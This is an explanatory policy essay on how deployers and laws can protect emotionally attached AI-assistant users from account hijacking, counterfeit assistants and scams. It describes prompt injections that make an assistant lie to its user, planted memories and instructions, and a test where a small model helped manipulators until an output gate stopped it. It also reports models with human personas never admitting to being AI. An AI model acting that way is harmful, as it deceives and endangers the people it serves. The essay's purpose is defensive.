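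The main drawback is that users can lock themselves out. According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, users need at least two ways to sign in and must save a set of recovery keys. Anyone who uses a recovery key waits 48 hours before the account unlocks, which gives the real owner time to notice a thief. Support staff cannot reset the login, so a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. For an attached user, this would be the same loss that an extortionist threatens. The widower could give his daughter a recovery key for safekeeping, but she could then use it to get into the account.

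Passkeys also don't protect session tokens, which browsers store in small files called cookies. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* notes that cookies stolen by malware keep working even after the victim removes the malware. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that software alone cannot reliably prevent the theft, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser.

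Google's remedy is to make stolen cookies useless. When the user logs in, a security chip in the computer creates a pair of keys, and the private key never leaves the chip. The site then issues short-lived cookies. To get a new one, the browser has to prove that it has the private key. A thief who has copied a cookie to another computer cannot renew it, and it soon expires.

Google released this protection in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. By late May it was on by default for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure. Each website has to add support for the protection, and malware on the victim's computer could still act through the browser.

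Alerts help only if someone acts on them. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Clear scam warnings meant bank not liable for fraud loss* (2026) describes a New Zealand case in which someone reset a woman's online banking password and set up the bank's app on a new device. The bank texted her, but the next day $16,700 left accounts she shared with her husband. In a British case, bank staff followed up an alert about a new device themselves. They suspected an account takeover but discovered a romance fraud. A deployer that only emails the widower about a new login relies on him to understand the email and respond in time.

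Step-up authentication can limit the damage from an intruder who is already logged in. The deployer could require the passkey again before anyone exports the conversation history, changes the persona or edits the assistant's standing instructions. An intruder using a stolen session could still read conversations on the screen, but could not download years of them at once or secretly change how the assistant behaves. OpenAI does not list such checks among the protections in its strictest setting, although users may have to sign in again to turn the setting off.

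Delaying deletion may work better than adding another check. If the deployer kept every deleted companion for a month, a criminal who threatened to erase one would have little leverage. The delay would also help against an abusive partner who can unlock the victim's phone. But a user who wants intimate conversations gone would have to wait, and the deployer would have to keep those conversations secure in the meantime.

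### Proving that the assistant is genuine

Asking an assistant what it is doesn't verify its identity, because it may answer however it has been instructed to. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each whether it was an AI, using five wordings 20 times each. The models didn't admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. A counterfeit assistant could likewise claim to be the user's own assistant.

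The simplest way to prove an assistant's identity is to use a single official channel. If the company promises that the assistant will speak only inside its own app, users can treat every telephone call, text message or account on another service as false, however familiar it sounds. But the company has to keep this promise. Once it launches a telephone service or sends users a link to a new app, they have to work out which calls and links are real.

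Digital signatures could identify individual messages. The deployer uses a private key to compute a signature, s, for each message, m, and the user's app checks it with a matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = true or false

A signature check fails if anyone changes a word of the signed message, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature. The check could expose a message that a malicious browser extension had rewritten, as long as the extension could not also tamper with the check. It would not expose a prompt injection, because the deployer would sign the attacker's lie along with the rest of the assistant's reply.

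The deployer could also add a watermark to the assistant's voice, a pattern that people cannot hear but software can detect. A clone made with other software would lack the watermark. However, if an attacker got the genuine assistant to read out a script, that speech would carry the watermark too. A poor telephone line might also damage the watermark. Someone still has to notice when a signature or watermark is missing, and banks have found that customers seldom do.

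In the 2000s, several banks asked customers to choose a picture, called a site-authentication image. The banks showed the picture on their login pages and told customers not to enter their password if it was missing. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested this defence with 67 customers of one bank, who did routine banking tasks on a laptop in a Harvard classroom. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the others played a role with test accounts.

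The researchers made the site look less secure with each task. They began by removing the browser's signs of a secure connection, and all 63 people whose behaviour they could confirm still logged in. Next they replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, and 58 of 60 people entered their passwords, including 23 of the 25 using their own accounts. Finally, they put a full-page warning in front of the login page, advising people to leave. Of the 22 people using their own accounts whose response they could confirm, eight logged in anyway.

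Most of the participants were students and may have felt obliged to finish the tasks. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, addressed these criticisms with 482 people recruited online. Participants logged in to a simulated bank from wherever they usually worked, most of them five times over at least five days, and were paid the money "deposited" in their accounts. When the picture and its caption disappeared, 73% entered their passwords. Making people click on the picture at every login did not make it more effective, but a blinking picture did discourage some people from logging in once it was gone. Higher pay and reminders about security made no difference.

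An earlier study by Herzberg and Margulies had a better result, with about 60% of users detecting a fake site from the missing picture. But the participants were computer science students who knew attacks were coming and earned bonus marks for catching them. The researchers also excluded the 26% who did not try.

A badge or watermark on an assistant's messages would probably fail in the same way. The upgrade notice gave bank customers a reason to ignore the missing picture, and users of AI assistants are even more used to upgrades. The picture could also create false confidence. One of Schechter's participants said he had ignored the full-page warning because he then saw the correct picture. A valid badge on an injected message might similarly reassure the widower.

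The full-page warning worked better, probably because people could not overlook it. It stopped 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts. An app should therefore check signatures itself and refuse to display any message that fails, instead of leaving the widower to look for a badge. An app cannot do this for a telephone call, so he still has to remember that his assistant never calls.

### Requests the assistant can never make

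A deployer can also make the genuine assistant less useful to an attacker by guaranteeing that it will never ask for money or passwords, or suggest moving to another channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes many fraudulent requests that such a rule would cover. A network in Cambodia told its targets to make deposits to unlock rewards, pay activation fees and invented fines, and send screenshots to prove that they had paid. It also told them to keep the conversations secret, so the rule should also ban requests for secrecy.

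A rule that exists only in the assistant's written instructions is weak, because an attacker's instructions can compete with it. Software outside the model can inspect each reply before the user sees it, and nothing in the conversation can rewrite that software. The simplest version could remove every link and telephone number not on an approved list, but recognising a subtle request for money takes a second model.

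In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) compared written instructions with an outside check on a related problem, an assistant that helps one person manipulate another. They wrote 110 requests, half as manipulators and half as people worried about being manipulated. A small model running in OpenClaw gave harmful help in 39 cases. A general safety instruction reduced this only to 34. The researchers then added a gate, in which a second model scored each reply to a manipulator and software replaced the harmful ones with a refusal, which reduced the number to zero.

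The finding of no harmful replies after the gate warrants some caution, because the same model scored replies for both the gate and the final results. Any harmful reply it failed to recognise would pass through the gate and be counted as safe. A different model also found no harmful replies after the gate, which makes the result more convincing. But human judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful, so it is unclear exactly what counts as harmful. The experiment also did not test a hijacked assistant.

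In the main test, the gate also had information on which requests came from manipulators. Without it, the gate still stopped all the harmful replies but blocked one answer it should have allowed. Someone had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The assistant's answer discussed this tactic in detail, and the gate wrongly classified it as an example of the tactic.

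A filter that blocked every mention of payments could make an assistant worse at preventing fraud, because the assistant could not tell a widower that a letter demanding payment looked fake. But if the filter allows such discussion, an attacker could have the assistant describe a pension fund as unsafe without asking the widower to do anything.

Many companion apps sell subscriptions and extras, which complicates a rule that the companion never asks for money. The apps could move all sales to a separate screen that the model cannot write to, so that any request for money in the conversation would break the rule. Some deployers may resist this, because users will probably buy more from a companion they love than from a payment page.

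An outside check covers only messages that pass through it. It can stop some requests that come from prompt injection, poisoned memories or altered instructions, but not those from a counterfeit app or from malware that writes directly to the screen. Publicising the rule might help people recognise a counterfeit that asks for money, though this again relies on them to notice.

### Detecting fraud in conversations

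Deployers already use moderation tools to look for harmful content in conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on romance-baiting scams: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons, they used 250 dialogues written by a language model rather than real victims' messages. Each dialogue covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

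The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%. The researchers checked these alerts and found that all of them were mistakes, so the true detection rate for all three tools was zero. In one case, a tool classified a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

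The tools failed because they check messages one at a time, and each message in a fake courtship is kind and harmless. OpenAI's and Google's tools, which look mainly for abusive language, also missed every tax-scam and online-shopping-scam dialogue. Llama Guard flagged 98% of the tax scams and 76% of the shopping scams, which contained threats or suspicious requests for money.

This was a hard test, because the romance-baiting dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. A tool with access to the later request might do better. But a gang can use an AI for the courtship and have a person make the request elsewhere, and then the AI company sees only the part that looks harmless.

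Gressel and colleagues recommend tools that monitor whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. That pattern would not distinguish an attack on the widower from his ordinary conversations, since he already talks to his assistant about his wife and his pension. A sudden change would be a better sign. The deployer can see whether a new device has logged in, whether someone has edited the assistant's instructions, and whether the assistant has started recommending something new.

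Newer models may be better at combining such signs. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 online safety experts, including scam specialists. The experts expected generative AI to help attackers outpace existing defences at first, and later to give defenders more advanced ones.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and attackers have hijacked 1,000 of their accounts. A detector catches 95% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It correctly flags 950 accounts, but it also flags 1% of 9,999,000, or 99,990 accounts where nothing is wrong. The probability that a flagged account is really hijacked is:

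950 / (950 + 99,990) ≈ 0.0094

Fewer than one alert in 100 is true. If staff spent five minutes on each, checking them all would take about 8,400 hours, and almost all the private conversations they read would belong to people who had not been attacked. Warning all the flagged users automatically would take less staff time, but it would tell nearly 100,000 people, some of them attached to their assistant, that it might be an impostor when it was not.

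The deployer can improve these odds by using the detector only on accounts that are already suspicious for some other reason. Suppose 50,000 accounts have recently had both a login from a new device and a change to the assistant's instructions, and 800 of the 1,000 hijacked accounts are among them. The table assumes the detector is equally accurate in this smaller group.

| | All accounts | Accounts with both warning signs |
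|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Hijacked accounts among them | 1,000 | 800 |
| True alerts | 950 | 760 |
| False alerts | 99,990 | 492 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 61% |
| Hijacked accounts missed, out of 1,000 | 50 | 240 |

Staff could realistically investigate 1,252 alerts, but the number of hijacked accounts the deployer misses would rise almost fivefold. The deployer would also miss most prompt injections, which don't require anyone to log in.

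### Warnings and pauses

A deployer that suspects fraud can warn the user, but warnings alone have a poor record. American banks and credit unions told the US Government Accountability Office that customers often ignore scam warnings until it is too late, according to ABA Banking Journal. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026) describes a survey and experiment with 3,157 Australians, in which 30% of scam victims had suspected a scam and gone ahead anyway. Before they realised what was happening, 87% of victims had made no independent check, many because they thought it unnecessary or did not know how.

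Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) suggests a better approach. APP stands for "authorised push payment", meaning the victim sends the money. In this British experiment, 8,606 people used different versions of a simulated banking app to decide on three invented payments, one of them fraudulent. They could earn a little real money for correct choices.

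With an ordinary banking app, 22% of participants made the fraudulent payment. A version that asked about the payment and showed warnings only when it seemed risky did no better. But when that version also had prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank, only 4% did. The researchers suggest that people may need a reminder that they can stop, and an easy way to do it, more than they need information about fraud. The warnings may also have been unconvincing.

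The buttons also stopped some legitimate payments. People completed 57% of these payments with the ordinary app and about 50% with the version that cut fraud to 4%. These results were preliminary, and some of the legitimate payments may have looked suspicious. The participants also had no relationship with the supposed recipients, and people influenced by someone they love might ignore the buttons.

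An assistant's app could offer similar choices. If the assistant recommended that the widower move his savings or gave him an unfamiliar telephone number, the app could show buttons to save the advice until tomorrow or to call his bank on its official number. The buttons would have to be outside the conversation, where an attacker who controlled the assistant's words could not explain them away.

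*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, suggests that a warning's effect may also depend on whether people see it while deciding to buy something or while making the payment. Banks typically see only the payment, but the deployer of a hijacked assistant could warn the victim while they were still deciding. It would have to use warnings sparingly. In the Open Banking experiment, messages about how much money people could lose worked less well when the fraud came in the last of the three payments, perhaps because people had got used to them.

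### Restoring the assistant and telling the user

After an attack, the deployer has to lock the intruder out by cancelling every session and replacing the stolen login. It can then restore the persona, instructions and memories from a copy saved before the attack. This also reverses any deletions, so the widower would get back the record of his wife. But the deployer has to know when the attack began, because a copy saved after that point would include the attacker's changes, and one saved too long before it would be missing some of his genuine conversations.

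The deployer also has to tell the user that some of the assistant's messages came from an attacker. Banks have a harder version of this conversation with victims of romance fraud. In *Combating romance fraud* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, in which victims had lost between £100 and £428,249. In 42% of the cases, victims gave their bank misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence, and one supplied fabricated documents.

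The most helpful bank staff asked detailed questions and gave victims ways to check the fraudster's story, such as searching for the original source of a photograph. One employee described similar frauds to a customer, who had begun to suspect the truth by the time the employee called back. Another firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. A firm that relied heavily on standard chat scripts had poor outcomes in nearly all of its cases that the FCA reviewed. The review covered only people who had lost money, so it cannot show how often the better methods succeed.

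These cases suggest that an automated notice would be a poor way to tell an attached user about a hijacking, especially if it appeared in the chat window the attacker had used. An employee of the company could instead reach the widower by a contact method he had chosen beforehand and ask him to open the app himself. The employee should not ask for a code, a password or a payment, because fraudsters often offer recent victims help.

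The app could then label the false messages and leave them in place, so he could see what the attacker had told him, what he had revealed in reply, and which conversations were genuine. That might make the news easier to accept, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Prompt injection makes the explanation more complicated because the assistant did write the messages. It would be more honest to tell him that a hidden instruction in an email caused the assistant to mislead him, and to show him the email, than to reassure him that the messages "were not from the assistant". He might then trust the assistant less, with good reason.

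Victims may still need protection after the repair is finished. In 15% of the FCA's cases, the customer had already been defrauded while with the same firm. Some firms responded with regular calls, closer monitoring or temporary limits on transfers. A deployer could similarly require stronger checks for a few months after a hijacking.

Relatives could help, but banks in the review sometimes hesitated to act on a family's warning because the customer had not authorised them to discuss the account with relatives. The widower could avoid this by naming a trusted contact in advance. The deployer could then tell his daughter that someone had broken into his assistant account, without letting her read what he had said about her.

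### The assistant as a scam adviser

An assistant can also protect its user from fraud. If someone calls the widower and claims to be his daughter's lawyer, he can describe the call to his assistant and ask whether it sounds genuine. This is quicker than finding an expert and less embarrassing than asking his daughter, and many of the Australian victims had no such way to check.

Many people already use ChatGPT to check for scams. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimated in September 2025 that they sent it about 15 million messages a month for this purpose. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. OpenAI also found, for each scam operation in that report, examples of ChatGPT correctly identifying it as a scam.

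OpenAI has a stake in these estimates. They do not measure how much money people saved or how often ChatGPT reassured someone who was talking to a fraudster. One person may send several messages about the same scam, and a fraudster may use one answer to deceive hundreds of people.

Tan's experiment is a small independent test of the advice. In one part, the researchers wrote 30 requests as if from people who were anxious, lonely or full of self-doubt and feared manipulation. None of the assistant's answers helped the manipulator. One AI judge rated 70% of the answers as protective, and another rated all of them as protective. The assistant was a small model running on a local computer, so the best commercial assistants would probably do better.

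Older people, who lose the most to romance fraud, use this help less. In a poll of 1,034 American adults that OpenAI cites, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older adults had. Nearly two-thirds of the older group said they would likely use a free, simple tool for this. OpenAI has since worked with AARP, an organisation for older Americans, on lessons that present ChatGPT as a "second pair of eyes" to use alongside a person's own judgement.

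This defence fails if the assistant giving the second opinion is the one under attack, because the fraudster could make it tell the widower that the false lawyer was genuine. For any decision about money, he would do better to ask a different assistant in a separate account, without pasting in the first one's reasoning, or to call his bank on the number printed on his card.

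## What deployers owe attached users

Most of these defences cost the deployer money, and some are inconvenient for users, so their adoption depends partly on the law. As of December 2026, laws written for companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide, telling users that they are talking to a machine, and manipulation by the deployer. Protection against outsiders comes mostly from general data security and consumer protection laws, which work better for stolen conversations than for an assistant that an attacker has turned against its user.

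### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Its main requirement, set out in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is that operators have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users regularly that the companion is not human, but neither duty addresses third parties who might exploit a user's attachment.

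New York's law may not apply to the widower's assistant if it is an ordinary ChatGPT account. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a wider definition. It excludes a productivity bot only if productivity is its sole use, so a general-purpose assistant that can sustain a relationship probably counts as a companion.

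The California law requires deployers to have a self-harm protocol and to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But weak security is not a violation, so the widower could not use this law to sue a deployer for letting a thief into his account, though he would keep his rights under other laws.

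In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law protects only children, and most of its duties begin in July 2027 (California Legislature, 2026). Operators will have to assess the risk of several harms to children, including reasonably foreseeable financial harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. These duties might cover fraud by someone who uses a companion chatbot to get money from a child, although the law does not mention outside attackers.

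Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from asking a child to spend money to maintain the relationship, or from encouraging the child to hide that they use it. Because these rules cover what the companion does, whoever caused it, an operator that did nothing to prevent such requests might be liable even if an outsider planted one, but no court has considered the point. Persistent memory will be off by default for most children, which leaves less for a thief to steal or an attacker to poison. Independent audits start by 2029, but operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most of the small companies whose apps have leaked conversations.

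New York passed its own law for minors in October 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. It bans companions from encouraging minors to keep secrets and from using personal matters that minors disclosed in an earlier session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not require deployers to keep intruders out. By contrast, Holt (2026) reports in *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* that a separate New York law aims to improve the security of connected baby monitors.

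Other states have followed a similar pattern. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) notes that Oregon and Washington went beyond California by regulating designs that keep people engaged. Before the autumn signings, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. The tracker's categories include disclosure, age checks, self-harm, advertising and limits on sharing data, but not security against outsiders. The tracker records only selected provisions, so an individual law could still require such security.

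Some proposals do address security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found data-security requirements in bills from Florida, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. North Carolina's *Senate Bill 963*, which has not become law, would require licensed health chatbots to encrypt data, audit their security every six months, and tell affected consumers about a breach within 48 hours.

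The most relevant proposal for adults is the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill from three consumer and privacy groups. It would require every chatbot provider to maintain and publish a security programme in proportion to the amount and sensitivity of the conversations it holds, and would let users sue if the provider did not. Members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026, according to EPIC (2026), one of the three groups.

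### Data security and consumer protection

The FTC can act against weak security without a law specific to AI companions. Federal law already bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. It alleged that intruders took over customers' accounts and used the cameras' speakers to threaten and insult people in their homes, including children and older people. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and improve its security.

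The FTC's case against Ring is a close American precedent for a hijacked assistant, because the intruders spoke through a product that people had installed in their homes. However, the case also concerned employees who watched customers' videos, and Ring settled, so no court ruled on what the company owed. Individual victims cannot sue under the FTC Act.

The FTC's main action on companions and a lawsuit by eight states both focus mainly on the deployer's own conduct. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement and handle personal information. The states are also using consumer law. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children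 and deceived adults.

Every American state has a breach-notification law, but many of these laws apply only to listed kinds of data, such as a name with a bank account number or an email address with its password. Some states also cover health information. A leaked transcript about a user's quarrel with a daughter may not be covered in any state, although it could be more useful to a blackmailer than a card number that the bank can cancel.

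In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and requires security appropriate to the risk. A company must normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring these reports only for high-risk breaches.

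The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the loss or alteration of personal data, as well as its disclosure. It could therefore cover an intruder who deletes the widower's assistant or plants false memories about him, if a security failure made this possible. The definition fits prompt injection less well. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant tell him one lie, and nobody reads or changes his data, there may be no breach to report.

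The EU's AI Act adds little protection here. It requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting certain vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability. It also requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, but only if they are classed as "high-risk", which companions normally are not. The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful because, from December 2027, it will require makers of most software and connected devices to design them securely and fix flaws. Smart-home assistants and internet-connected toys that talk will need stricter checks.

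### China's duty to intervene

China has gone furthest in requiring deployers to protect users from financial loss. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt unless they also do this.

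The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), requires encryption, access controls and plans for responding to security incidents. If a provider discovers that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This rule applies no matter who caused the loss, so a provider that noticed a fraudster emptying the widower's savings would have to act even if the fraudster had never interfered with the assistant.

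The rules also ban psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, and content that induces them to reveal private information. Providers must give older users prominent safety warnings and respond promptly when they ask for help. But where no other law sets a penalty, the fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to suspend the service would be a much stronger threat.

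The duty to intervene also reduces users' privacy. A provider can discover an impending financial loss only if the user mentions it and a person or software is monitoring the conversation. The rules require providers to respect privacy while identifying risks, but do not specify how.

### Who pays after a scam

None of these rules guarantees that victims get their money back. Since October 2024, however, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the victim may have to pay the first £100. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

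Suppose a hijacked assistant persuades the widower to transfer £40,000 to a fraudster's British bank account. His bank and the fraudster's would normally split the cost of refunding him, and the assistant's deployer would pay nothing. If he instead bought cryptocurrency in his own name and sent it to a fake trading platform, as many victims of romance-baiting do, the refund scheme would probably not cover him.

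Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in 2025, lets the government designate industries whose members must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Serious failures carry fines of about A$50 million. The government chose banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms as the first industries, and did not name AI assistants. A victim can seek compensation from a company that broke its obligations, and several companies may share the cost. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that online platforms should repay banks for some fraud losses if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and left it up.

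The Australian approach would suit assistants better than automatic reimbursement. A deployer can't see the payment and may have had no way to stop it. If it had to refund every loss that followed a conversation, it might refuse to discuss money or turn away older customers. Requiring refunds only when the deployer neglected a defined precaution would avoid this, but legislators would have to choose the precautions.

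### The case for a stronger duty

One argument for a stronger duty is that deployers profit from attachment, so they should bear some of its costs. Attached users keep paying for subscriptions, and some buyers of virtual partners have spent thousands of dollars. This argument applies most clearly to companion apps that sell affection. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose deployer may earn no more from an attached user than from someone who uses it for spreadsheets.

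A second argument concerns who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. American courts use a related test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand expressed in 1947 as a formula:

B < P × L

A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

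Suppose again that attackers hijack 1,000 of an assistant's 10 million accounts in a year and that victims lose an average of $2,000, or $2 million in total. If stronger checks before sensitive changes would prevent half of that loss, they are worth up to $1 million a year to users, and a large deployer could probably add them for less. If each user instead spent ten minutes a year inspecting their settings, that would take almost 1.7 million hours in total, and many users would not know what to look for.

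The calculation leaves out grief and humiliation, and including them would justify spending more. But it does not always support placing the duty on the deployer, because banks are better placed to stop the payment and users are better placed to notice a relative reading over their shoulder.

The third argument compares an assistant to a doctor or lawyer. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that some online companies resemble these professionals because people have to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily check what they do with it. He said such companies should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), arguing that companies should not use data or design products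 in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

The North Carolina proposals draw on this idea. According to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*, an earlier bill would ban chatbot designs that significantly conflict with the best interests of "trusting parties". BillTrack50 describes a similar duty in Senate Bill 963 for platforms with large revenues or many users.

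A duty of loyalty mainly restrains the deployer itself. The duties of confidentiality and care matter more against outsiders, because a loyal company can still be careless. A therapist who leaves patients' notes in an unlocked car has failed them, even without betraying them for profit. If the widower's deployer owed him professional care, it would have to consider what a thief could do with a year of his confidences, as well as whether its security met the industry's usual standard.

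Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the whole approach in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company whose profits depend on exploiting users' data can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that calling it a fiduciary could distract from stronger regulation. This criticism has less force against a duty of care. Shareholders gain nothing when a thief empties a customer's account, so their interests usually conflict with the customer's only over how much to spend on keeping thieves out.

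### Objections to a stronger duty

There is a good case that ordinary security duties are enough to protect attached users from data theft. No documented attack has depended on a user's affection for an assistant, and strong logins and encrypted servers protect all users, attached or not. The GDPR already requires more security where the risk is greater, so regulators could take attachment into account without a new law. In the United States, though, breach notification rules often do not cover intimate conversations. Existing duties also focus on data, but an attacker who speaks through the assistant may not need to steal any. The case for new rules is strongest in these two areas.

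Privacy is a more serious problem. A deployer that searches intimate conversations for fraud exposes them to its staff and software, and most of its alerts will be false. If it also labels users as lonely or dependent, it creates a list that fraudsters would want to steal. Winters and colleagues propose banning emotional profiling beyond what a user's request requires, but their exception for safety could still allow deployers to keep such a list.

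Many useful defences don't require deployers to read what users say. Deployers can offer passkeys, alert users to new logins and delay deletion. They can also check the assistant's replies for requests for money without keeping a record of the user's feelings. Deployers should take these measures first. Reading conversations is easier to justify after a user reports a problem, or when several technical signs suggest that an intruder has entered the account.

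Singling out attached users for protection also risks paternalism. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts the American and Chinese approaches. American laws largely let adults decide how close to be to an AI, and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm. China's rules treat users as vulnerable and aim to protect them more broadly. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, would extend the Chinese approach by considering users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs special protection.

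A widower might reasonably resent a company that decided he was too lonely to manage his money. He would have less reason to object if every user got the same protection from intruders. Deployers can also let people choose stricter settings or name a trusted contact without diagnosing them. British banks offer a useful precedent for treating vulnerable people differently. A customer's vulnerability strengthens their claim to a refund after a fraud but does not by itself restrict what they may do beforehand.

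Finally, small services may be unable to comply. In the example above, the expected losses for an app with 20,000 users would be $4,000 a year, from two hijackings. Halving that would save $2,000, which would not pay for much engineering. But small apps are responsible for many of the worst leaks. A small company can avoid some of the cost by letting people log in through Google or Apple and by storing fewer conversations. It can also delete intimate conversations, such as sexual confessions, sooner if it can't afford to protect years of them.

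Self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw pose a different problem, because there may be no company with access to the account. The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely private activities, and the Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The developers could still encrypt memory files by default and refuse connections from the internet unless the user allows them. But expecting volunteers to restore a stranger's stolen companion or refund his losses would be unreasonable.

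### Whether deployers should reduce attachment

A deployer could also try to make users less attached, so that attackers would have less to exploit. China requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and bars providers from making dependence a goal. North Carolina's proposed duty of loyalty would require health chatbots to include measures that limit patients' emotional dependence, according to the Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls this duty too sweeping and recommends narrower rules such as clear disclosure.

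Little evidence supports reducing attachment as a defence against outside attackers. No experiment has shown that attached users are more likely to obey a hijacked assistant than other users who trust it. People might confide less in a colder assistant, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that warmth has only a small effect on disclosure. A colder assistant would not stop attackers from stealing passwords or planting false memories.

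Attachment also has value for users. Browning (2026) focuses mainly on the legal and privacy risks of companions in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, but accepts that they may relieve loneliness and anxiety. Even China's rules encourage using them to keep older people company, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The widower may have only his assistant to talk to late at night on the anniversary of his wife's death. If the company made it distant for his safety, he would certainly lose that comfort to prevent a harm that might never happen. He might also become more receptive to a false offer to restore the old companion.

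A duty not to increase attachment through pressure is easier to defend. An assistant that pleads with users to stay or claims to suffer may make them easier for an extortionist to manipulate, and few users would miss this behavior. Winters and colleagues make a similar distinction, but by age. They would have providers assess the risk of emotional dependence for all users and, for minors only, disable features that create an unreasonable risk of it. Their definition of dependence includes distress at the thought of losing the chatbot, which is also a sign of attachment. Applied to adults, this definition would classify the widower's affection as a harm even if it made his life better.

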